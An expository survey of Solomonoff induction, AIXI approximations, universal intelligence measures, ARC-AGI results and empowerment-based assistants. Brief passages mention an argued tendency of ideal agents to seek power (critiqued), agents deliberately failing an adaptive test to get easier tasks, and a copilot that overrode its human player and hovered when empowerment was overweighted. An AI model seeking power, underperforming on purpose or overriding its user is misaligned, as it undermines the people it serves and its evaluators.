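In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, the best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The scissors rounds average zero, and the paper round, which comes every fourth round on average, is a certain win. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game has to discover that losing to rock is useful.

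These experiments were the first good evidence that an agent built on AIXI's design could learn several unfamiliar games. They are now mainly of historical interest. The agent needed thousands of moves to learn the simplest tasks and millions to learn poker, and every game it mastered required only a short memory.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues returned to general programs. They generated random programs in a small universal language, ran each one under memory and time limits, and trained neural networks to predict the output without giving them the programs.

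The method relies on a property of logarithmic loss. If one draws a program at random and then shows its output, the data come from a mixture $\xi$ of all the programs. The average loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

$$\text{loss}(\rho)=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

Training cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $\rho$ equals $\xi$. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as the mixture. Raising the limits on the programs would bring that mixture closer to Solomonoff's.

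The best networks came close to the ideal mixture on data from random context trees, where CTW can supply that mixture. Nobody can calculate the ideal for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' losses with a limit derived from the programs' lengths. Larger networks did better. Training on program output also helped Transformers, the type of network behind language models, with some other kinds of sequence. But the Transformers did poorly on sequences longer than the 256-symbol sequences they had trained on.

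Real training always leaves some excess loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much an excess of $\eta$ bits can increase the total squared error. Averaged over sources in the same proportions as in training, the increase is at most $0.69\eta$. For a particular source with weight $w$, the increase can be proportional to $\eta/w$. A source whose shortest program has $K$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the possible increase grows exponentially with the source's complexity.

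Suppose an opening has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, in the training mixture, and the source most likely to produce it then follows a fixed rule. A network could give each of the next 10,485 digits a probability of 50%, and its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits because the opening is so rare. Its total squared error on that source would exceed 5,000, whereas the exact mixture's error is at most 14 if the source also has a weight of $2^{-20}$.

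A model can therefore score well on average and still fail completely on rare sources. Li and Teng propose putting more of the important rare cases into the training data. If a family of sources makes up 1% of the data, the average damage over that family is proportional to $100\eta$, however rare the family was before.

Shane Legg proved a limit on all computable predictors in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any such predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor itself can generate the sequence that Putnam's construction builds to defeat it. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence that programs of up to $n$ bits can print must therefore have a complexity of roughly $n$ bits or more. Legg also showed that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians working in a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor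 is this powerful.

AIXItl has a short description even when $l$ is large. This is consistent with Legg's theorem because AIXItl covers only programs that finish within its time limit. A network with many parameters can also have low complexity. If a short script generates pseudo-random programs and trains a billion-parameter network on them, the script is a short description of the network. By Legg's theorem, this network fails on some sequences not much more complex than the script. Extra complexity has to come from outside the script, from real data or true randomness.

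### Are language models approximations of Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, even though they learn mostly from human text rather than the output of random programs. A language model can compress a text $x$, and the better it predicts $x$, the shorter the code. Wan and Mei consider programs that consist of this code, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They add up the weights of these programs for all seeds. The sum, $\overline{M}(x)$, cannot exceed Solomonoff's $M(x)$, which includes every program. Training shortens the code and so raises $\overline{M}(x)$.

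That much is sound, but Wan and Mei also state that $\overline{M}(x)$ approaches $M(x)$ as training improves the model. This does not follow, because a lower bound can rise without approaching the value it bounds. Their formula adds two bits for every token, or piece of text. After 1,000 tokens, $\overline{M}(x)$ is therefore at least $2^{2{,}000}$ times smaller than the probability the model assigns to the text, whereas $M(x)$ is smaller than that probability by at most a constant factor. A more efficient code would remove most of this gap. The extra bits also cancel when the weights are converted into next-token predictions, but one can conclude that those predictions match Solomonoff's only by assuming that $\overline{M}$ is already close to $M$.

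The construction also builds the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the programs don't have to include them. On a machine chosen beforehand, an eight-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter could add as many as 128 billion bits to each program. Such a program would hardly affect Solomonoff's predictions until it had saved about that many bits compared with much shorter programs.

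Wan and Mei tested one practical consequence by giving four small language models ten worked examples before asking them to classify texts. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, examples the model had classified with low confidence led to higher accuracy than those it had classified with high confidence, by 0.1 to 13 percentage points. Wan and Mei did not compare either set with randomly chosen examples. Even without Solomonoff's theory, one could expect a model to learn more from difficult cases.

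Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, raises the different objection that Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, while a language model learns from a set of separate documents. Joining the documents into one sequence adds information that was not in any of them, such as their order. Young therefore puts a prior over universal machines and updates it with each document. He proves that the resulting class of predictors is the same as Solomonoff's, so Solomonoff induction can account for learning from separate documents. This is not evidence that language models come close to it.

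Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the case against in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Their main argument is that minimising prediction loss makes a model match whatever data it receives, and that nothing in the loss favours short programs. This is correct, and it is why Grau-Moya and colleagues had to put the programs into the training data. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a trained network cannot learn to predict in Solomonoff's way. They also accept that a language model can be one component of a program-based predictor.

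The experiment compared 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against the KT rule on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% can never trail it by more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst stream. The best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Giving all three digits equal probability can never trail the KT rule by more than about 32 bits, so half of the models did worse on their worst streams than uniform guessing can do on any stream.

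This is good evidence that these models have no strong guarantee on streams of digits, but weaker evidence about Solomonoff induction, which has no fixed limit of 3.32 bits. If the KT rule takes 100 bits to write on the chosen machine, Solomonoff's mixture could trail it by 100 bits. The more relevant test is whether the deficit stops growing. Over 256 digits, it levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models and kept growing for three others.

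In another test, Zenil and colleagues asked whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of 177,591 simple programs, whatever the weights. They rejected this possibility in 80 of 91 cases. But Solomonoff induction would fail this test, because it also gives weight to programs outside the list. The measurements also depend on formatting. The researchers discarded any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, up to 83% for one model. They do not extend their conclusion to frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical.

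Neither side has settled the question. Wan and Mei establish a lower bound on Solomonoff's prior, and Zenil and colleagues show that low prediction loss alone does not make a model a Solomonoff predictor.

Some researchers instead use a language model to write the hypotheses and then weight them explicitly. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose six rules for each small grid puzzle. They multiplied each rule's accuracy by a simplicity score based on its length in tokens. The shortest rule scores one and the longest scores zero, so the longest gets no weight even if it is the only correct rule. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal, so it is only a proxy for Solomonoff's predictions.

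*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) keeps more of the theory. Its method uses a language model's probabilities as the prior over Python programs and asks the user what the intended program should output for selected inputs. If the intended program has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ and every answer supplies at least one bit of information, the method stops after at most 20 questions. It returns a program that agrees with the intended one on all the test inputs, unless a wrong program with a higher prior probability fits every answer. On a programming benchmark, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than the same language model choosing its own questions.

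### Can any predictor fail to count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg argues that calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction means nothing by itself, because every computable predictor qualifies for some choice of universal machine. This includes the predictor that always gives both digits a probability of 50%. One can design a universal machine that tosses coins unless its program begins with a hundred 1s, in which case it runs the rest as an ordinary program. If program length is capped at 50 bits, the approximation is exactly the coin-tossing predictor. As the cap rises past 100 bits, the approximations start to approach a Solomonoff prior.

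Sterkenburg therefore considers the advice to approximate the ideal very weak. It gives no way to choose a machine or to tell which of two feasible approximations is better, and every feasible approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The advice then amounts roughly to including as many hypotheses as possible.

Advocates would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. Sterkenburg replies that every predictor favours hypotheses that are simple in some coding scheme, and that the guarantees come from including a hypothesis, not from how one measures its simplicity. An experiment by Zenil and colleagues fits this view. A mixture of short programs was given 16 digits and predicted the next 64. It got 75% right when all programs that fitted the data had equal weight, and 65% when shorter ones had more weight.

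In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), Sven Neth argues that defenders' answers to two familiar problems do not work together. The first problem is that Solomonoff's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that the predictions from any two machines converge as data accumulate, if the data come from a computable source. The second problem is that the predictions are uncomputable, and defenders answer it by proposing computable approximations. But the convergence theorem applies to the uncomputable predictors, and convergence can fail for their approximations.

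For example, suppose two forecasters consider only programs of up to 50 bits. The program for the sequence 010101… takes 40 bits on the first forecaster's machine and 60 on the second's. The first forecaster soon becomes almost certain of every digit. The second may keep giving each digit a probability of 50%, however much data it sees, if no shorter program on its machine captures the pattern. Raising the cap to 60 bits would resolve this disagreement, but the same kind of disagreement can arise over a longer program.

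The best reply is to give up universality and fix the list of hypotheses before anyone sees the predictor or the data. Sterkenburg's construction then no longer applies, because it depends on choosing the machine to suit the predictor, and whether a predictor stays within a certain regret of the mixture becomes a factual question. Neth's dilemma is also no longer a problem within the list, because two forecasters who mix the same computable hypotheses with different positive weights can both calculate their predictions, and they converge if one of those hypotheses is the true source. CTW meets this standard for context trees.

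This reply works, but it makes the list an assumption about the world that needs its own defence, as it does for any other learning method, and that is much of what the critics wanted accepted. Li and Teng show that the choice of machine can quickly start to matter. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, a predictor trained for one machine keeps its average guarantee on the other, but the effect of its training error can grow by a factor of up to $4^c$. That is about 1,000 for five bits and $10^{60}$ for 100 bits.

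### Self-AIXI and empowerment

An approximation of AIXI also has to simplify planning, since AIXI considers every possible series of future actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead. It keeps a mixture of policies, weighted by how well each has predicted the agent's past actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action and then behaving as predicted, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by one step and becomes evidence for later predictions.

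Under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Self-AIXI avoids exhaustive planning but still uses a mixture over all computable environments, so it remains uncomputable.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect this agent with empowerment. They add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective for the divergence between its mixture of policies $\zeta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They then write the variational lower bound on the information that a series of actions $z$ carries about the later history $h$ as

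$$\mathcal{E}=I(z;h)-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i).$$

As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, so the divergence disappears and the bound rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment. Such an agent would therefore seek power both for its own sake and to secure future reward.

The paper states three assumptions: the true environment has a positive weight in the agent's mixture, the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can feasibly approximate empowerment. The convergence also requires the mixture to include the optimal policy. The paper reports no experiments.

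Even with these assumptions, the conclusion does not follow. The derivation treats the variational method's decoder as a policy, but the decoder infers actions from their results, whereas a policy chooses actions based on what happened before. If one accepts this step, a smaller divergence still only brings the bound closer to $I(z;h)$, without increasing $I(z;h)$. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all ways of acting, but the derivation considers only $\pi^*$.

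Suppose an agent has two buttons that each reliably light their own lamp, and only the left lamp earns a reward. The optimal agent always presses the left button. Once Self-AIXI has learned to do the same, the divergence is zero, but its actions also carry no information, because they never vary. The potential empowerment of its situation is one bit before and after learning. Such an agent may still seek power when more control would bring more reward, but that is the ordinary instrumental motive, and the derivation does not establish a separate one.

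## Can an ideal measure of intelligence be computed or estimated?

No program can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Even an exact score would depend on which universal machine is used to measure simplicity, and that choice cannot be made by adding computing power. Practical tests estimate narrower quantities, either by running agents on random programs or by giving them puzzles that people designed.

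### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed one. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the formula.

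Some simple agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. Suppose an environment gives a reward whenever the agent switches between "up" and "down". An agent that only tracks which action has brought the highest average reward cannot exploit this, but one that also remembers its previous action can. Legg and Hutter argue that the second agent can exploit every regularity that the first can, so it should score higher. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one.

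Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 10 counts $2^{20}$ times, or about a million times, as much as one of complexity 30. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight. They object that a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score. But complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so they can still matter as a group, to a degree that depends on the machine.

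Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment with intricate observations that always gives the full reward is complex, but every agent succeeds in it. In another environment, an agent may encounter the complexity only after one particular series of 20 button presses, which an agent choosing between two buttons at random would find about once in a million attempts. Legg and Hutter accept this because they chose the weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, not to measure how hard each task is.

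### Why nobody can calculate the score

The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which a program can approximate only from above. An environment whose shortest known program is 60 bits long may turn out to have a 30-bit program, and its true weight is then at least a billion times the estimate.

The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and no program can identify exactly which ones belong in it. Some candidates stop producing output partway through, and others stay within the limit on total reward for a billion steps and then exceed it.

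Finally, the measure counts rewards over an endless future. An environment may give no reward for a million steps and then a reward of one, so no fixed trial length is enough for every environment. Discounting would solve this, but Legg and Hutter decided against a fixed discount because it limits how far ahead an agent plans. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, the limit is about 20 steps, which is too short for some tasks.

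*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of universal intelligence that is easier to approximate. It discounts future rewards and, like Solomonoff's prior, includes programs that get stuck. If the agent is itself a program, the score is lower semicomputable under any computable discount, because no reward is negative and simulating more environments for longer can only raise the estimate. Stopping early gives a lower bound with an unknown error, because a program that has not yet responded may never do so or may be about to give the full reward.

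### The choice of universal machine

Switching to another universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits. But a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by about 1,000, which is enough to change the scores drastically.

Leike and Hutter show how the choice of machine can largely determine an agent's score. For example, adding ten bits to the front of every program on an ordinary machine leaves those programs with about 0.1% of their former weight. The remaining 99.9% can go to a single environment that gives full reward forever to an agent whose first action is "left" and nothing to any other agent. An agent that starts with "left" then scores at least 0.999, while one that starts with "right" scores at most 0.001, however well it does in every other environment.

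Leike and Hutter use a more elaborate trap to prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the maximum on some machine. The trap behaves like an ordinary mixture of worlds as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent does anything else, it never receives another reward.

AIXI is vulnerable too. If its prior comes from such a machine, it follows the favoured policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above some tiny threshold, because the prior assigns a high probability to disaster after any departure. If the favoured policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum when evaluated on an ordinary machine.

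More computing power does not help, because these theorems are about exact scores. More data also does not help in the way it does for prediction. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to Solomonoff induction's total loss over a whole sequence, so the effect on its average loss fades. But an agent may be unable to undo a bad first action, and if it expects every alternative to be bad, it may never try the one that would correct that belief.

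Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. One proposal is that the chosen machine and some standard machine should each be able to simulate the other with a short program. A rigged machine might meet this requirement. For a margin of 0.001, it needs only ten extra bits to simulate the standard machine. The program that lets the standard machine simulate the rigged one mainly has to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, so it can also be fairly short if both are simple. Someone must also choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

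Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect very powerful agents to score well on any machine if they can first practise on sample environments. In the example above, an agent would learn to start with "left". This reply works for agents that can learn almost anything, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that the machine still matters for more limited agents. On a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, tasks involving lists would dominate the score.

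### Random programs as an intelligence test

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating programs at random. Every extra symbol makes a particular program less likely, so simple environments turn up more often and need no explicit weights. The estimate is the agent's average result over $N$ sampled programs:

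$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

Here $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent received in one trial with program $p_i$. This saves a great deal of computation. An earlier test required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. The agent's actions appear on the program's input tape. The program's first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its second is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it out twice, so the agent gets the most reward by always choosing the highest-numbered action.

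| Part of the definition | What AIQ uses instead |
|---|---|
| Weights based on Kolmogorov complexity | Random sampling of programs |
| Every computable environment | 10,000 sampled programs in each test, except for the slow MC-AIXI agent |
| Only programs that always respond | Only programs that take at most 1,000 steps for each response |
| An endless future with a cap on total reward | Episodes of fixed length, up to 100,000 actions, without discounting |

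Each program runs twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested a series of agents that they expected to differ in ability. The simplest, Random, chooses its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a method from 1989 that learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. The most advanced is MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI based on context trees. In episodes of 100,000 actions, the scores rose in the expected order of Random, Freq, the Q-learning agents and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes longer to learn, but the order of the others stayed the same.

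MC-AIXI's power also depends on two settings, the number of possible futures it samples before each action and its context depth, which is how much recent history it can use to make predictions. Its score kept rising with more samples but seemed to level off at a context depth of eight. Legg and Veness say that the error bars were too wide to be sure, and that greater depths might help only in episodes longer than the 50,000 actions they used.

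The error bars account for random sampling, but not for the programs that the test leaves out. If an agent's results in different environments have a standard deviation of 50 points, 10,000 independent samples give its average to within about one point, with 95% confidence. But about one program in ten exceeded the limit of 1,000 steps and was left out. If an agent scores 60 on the rest, counting the omitted programs could put its score anywhere from 44 to 64. Legg and Veness raised the limit and saw no measurable effect, so most of these programs probably never respond.

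Legg and Veness also varied the machine, for example by using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or by swapping the order of reward and observation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. But these are small changes to a single language, and Legg and Veness count this result as one data point for their view that simple, natural machines give sensible results.

They think no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. An experiment can show only that the theoretical measure behaves as expected when approximated, and that approximating it raises no insurmountable difficulty. This fairly describes their own evidence, since they judged the test by whether it ranked agents in the order they already expected. That check is reasonable for simple agents but cannot be used when nobody knows the right order.

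### Later studies of AIQ

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Ondřej Vadinský repeated Legg and Veness's AIQ experiments. The simpler agents' scores matched the original ones well, but MC-AIXI's did not. Contrary to the original findings, changing the number of available actions also had some effect on the results. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suspected that its environments might be too simple, because the differences between agents were small. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still considered AIQ the most suitable practical test then available.

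*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares Q-learning with two neural-network methods, including the widely used PPO. The AIQ scores differed greatly after short training, but all three methods reached a similar maximum with enough training. Vadinský and Zeman regard the findings as a sign that AIQ is useful, and it does seem to detect differences in how fast agents learn. The similar maximum is harder to interpret. The three methods may be about equally capable in the long run, or the environments may be too simple to reveal a difference.

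Pereyda (2025) uses the same initials, AIQ, for a different measure, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient, which evaluates a system across domains of varying complexity and dissimilarity.

### A test that adjusts to the agent

AIQ gives every agent the same mixture of environments, so it can waste time on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime" test that adapts to the agent and gives a usable score whenever the examiner stops it. It starts with the simplest environments and a trial of one microsecond. Each round then goes as follows:

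1. Choose an environment near the current level of complexity that the agent has not seen before.
2. Let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward, between −1 and 1.
3. Raise or lower the complexity in proportion to half the reward. At a complexity of 8, a reward of 0.5 raises it to 10 and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6.
4. Make the next trial half as long again.

After 35 rounds, the trials last more than one second, so the test soon reaches a human time scale without the examiner needing to know the agent's speed in advance.

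Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity with a variant of Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Like the Speed Prior, this variant is computable because it penalises slow programs. Their test also uses only environments in which an agent acting at random earns zero reward on average and the agent's actions continue to affect its reward.

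The design prevents some forms of cheating. An agent could fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the complexity of the environments falls only in proportion to the rewards it gives up. An agent could also act at random until it got lucky and then stop, so once an agent stops acting, the test gradually removes recent rewards from its average.

The final score is the average reward over all rounds. Even with these safeguards, an agent tested at complexities around 100 can get the same score as one tested at complexities around 10. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat the level of complexity as extra information and leave it out of the score.

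In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified universal intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a thesis from the same project, describes the aim as checking whether the scores matched the real difference in intelligence between the two. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning, so the scores did not match if we assume that people are more intelligent.

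This is a serious problem for the prototype but weaker evidence against the definition. Legg and Veness describe the environments as small networks of three, six or nine randomly connected states, in which the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. The researchers did not sample programs from a universal machine, and they estimated complexity with gzip, an ordinary compression program. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

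Legg and Hutter, however, had already considered that people might have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. If so, a perfect test might also rank people close to Q-learning. Defenders of the definition would then have to accept that universal intelligence differs from what most people mean by intelligence.

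### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of skill alone cannot measure intelligence, because a developer can buy skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, a task contributes

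$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are all measured against the shortest program that solves the task to a chosen standard. Generalisation difficulty is the share of this program that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. Priors are the share the system contains before it starts to learn, and experience is the share its training supplies.

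Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. The first had priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, so the task contributes $0.5/0.4=1.25$. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, so the task contributes $0.5/0.8=0.625$.

None of these quantities is computable, because each depends on Kolmogorov complexities. Measuring them for a language model would also require working out how much of a puzzle's solution was already present in the model's billions of parameters.

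Chollet therefore designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of handmade puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret. He wanted to give all solvers similar priors and very little experience of each task, so that differences in skill would reflect differences in efficiency. The score is a proxy for intelligence as Chollet defines it, and nobody has proved how far the two can differ.

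In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues object to choosing particular problems. Their test instead generates number sequences of increasing complexity, which models must continue or explain. In one experiment, specialised time-series models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple recursive pattern, the best model was right 70% of the time and two others barely 50%. On random sequences, all of them did about as well as guessing.

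Generating the problems removes one arbitrary choice but adds another, which is how to estimate complexity. The test uses the method that Vitányi criticised, which counts how often small programs produce each short string. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use their own estimator as the gold standard in the prediction task, so the results cannot show whether that standard is correct.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

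The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static grids with unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent must explore without instructions. People could solve all of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 scored under 1%. Harvey (2026) concluded in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that AI could not work out new things by trying them.

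That conclusion held for about eight months. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

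This is a large gain in ability, because models now solve environments that no frontier model solved in March, but it neither confirms nor refutes Chollet's definition of intelligence. The models may learn more from each action than their predecessors did, or their developers may have trained them on many similar games, so that they started with more of each solution. Either would raise the score, but only better learning would make a model more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

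Astra's two results illustrate the difficulty, since the same model gained almost 30 points from a change of setup. If the setup is part of the system, any useful knowledge it contains belongs to the system's priors, and an efficiency score would have to account for it. If the setup is outside help, the standard result is the relevant one, and there Astra is behind Fable. The order of two leading models can therefore depend on whether the tester counts the setup as part of the system.

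Legg and Hutter discuss a similar problem with randomness. If every sequence that passed a fixed list of statistical tests counted as random, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Their answer is to keep the ideal definition and look for better tests. The ARC series has developed in this way. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test. Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

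One advantage of tests based on random programs is that an examiner can generate new environments after the developer has finished training a model. But the developer can train the model on other environments from the same generator. To find out how much of a gain in score comes from more efficient learning, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of practice on similar environments, then compare how quickly each model masters new ones.

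## What happens when an assistant is trained on approximate human empowerment?

In small tests, assistants trained on approximate human empowerment have helped people without information about what those people wanted. Some have also hindered the person they were meant to help, or someone else nearby. The approximations cause some of these problems. The others would remain even with the exact value of the person's empowerment, and fixing them requires a different objective.

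### Help without a known goal

Most assistive systems try to infer a person's goal from the person's behaviour and then help with that goal, which works badly when the inference is wrong. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules that don't require inferring the person's goal. One of the rules is to keep the human's empowerment high, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* recounts.

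In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors for a person. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that wrongly guesses that the person wants to go through B leaves C shut. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C, and opening A or D would not increase that empowerment.

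Their method adds empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the estimated empowerment of the person, and $c$ sets how much it counts.

Du and colleagues first tried this on a small grid, where the assistant could move four heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. They estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. With this assistant, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, after 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that treated every cell as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one succeeded in only half of the trials. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block,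 which gave the assistant no further clue. Empowerment avoids the risk of guessing wrong, but it was slower than inference when the assistant had only two candidate goals and one of them was correct. In that case, inference never failed and took only 2.6 steps.

### Variance in place of capacity

Du and colleagues also wanted an assistant that could learn while a person played a fast computer game, which left no time to estimate empowerment. Instead, their program simulates a few random futures from the current state and measures the variance of the final states.

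Variance and empowerment can rank the same two situations in opposite orders. Someone who can reach only two points, ten metres to the left or right, has one bit of empowerment and a variance of 100. Someone who can reach any of seven points spaced a metre apart along a line has 2.8 bits and a variance of 4. Variance also includes movement that the person did not cause, so a gusty wind raises it without giving the person more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes weak noise that is the same everywhere.

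They also ran the proxy on the grid. With it, the person needed 6.7 steps instead of 4.8 when surrounded at the centre, and 8.8 instead of 5.2 when trapped in a corner. In one of the 100 corner trials, the person never reached the goal. Only the estimate had changed, so the approximation caused the delay, though a single failed trial is weak evidence about reliability.

In the game, Lunar Lander, a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with an ordinary AI copilot and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other. The copilot with the bonus steadied the craft, which gave players more time to steer. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, but this difference was not significant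 after correction for the number of questions.

Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right place, although neither could see where that was, so this was not a pure test of empowerment. The variance bonus measured the control that player and copilot had together, and it worked best with a weight of only 0.001. With a much larger weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Exact empowerment would probably have led to the same behaviour, because a craft in the air has many possible futures and landing ends the game, so the remedy was a smaller weight rather than a better estimate.

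### Counting the states a person can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways:

- the number of states the leader might reach within $n$ steps
- the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps
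- the entropy of the leader's next action

The second measure equals the leader's effective empowerment in a world without randomness and overestimates it otherwise. For example, a leader sliding about on ice may end up almost anywhere, so its entropy is high even though it has little influence over where it goes. However, the helper can estimate entropy by watching the leader, whereas the method of Du and colleagues needs a simulator.

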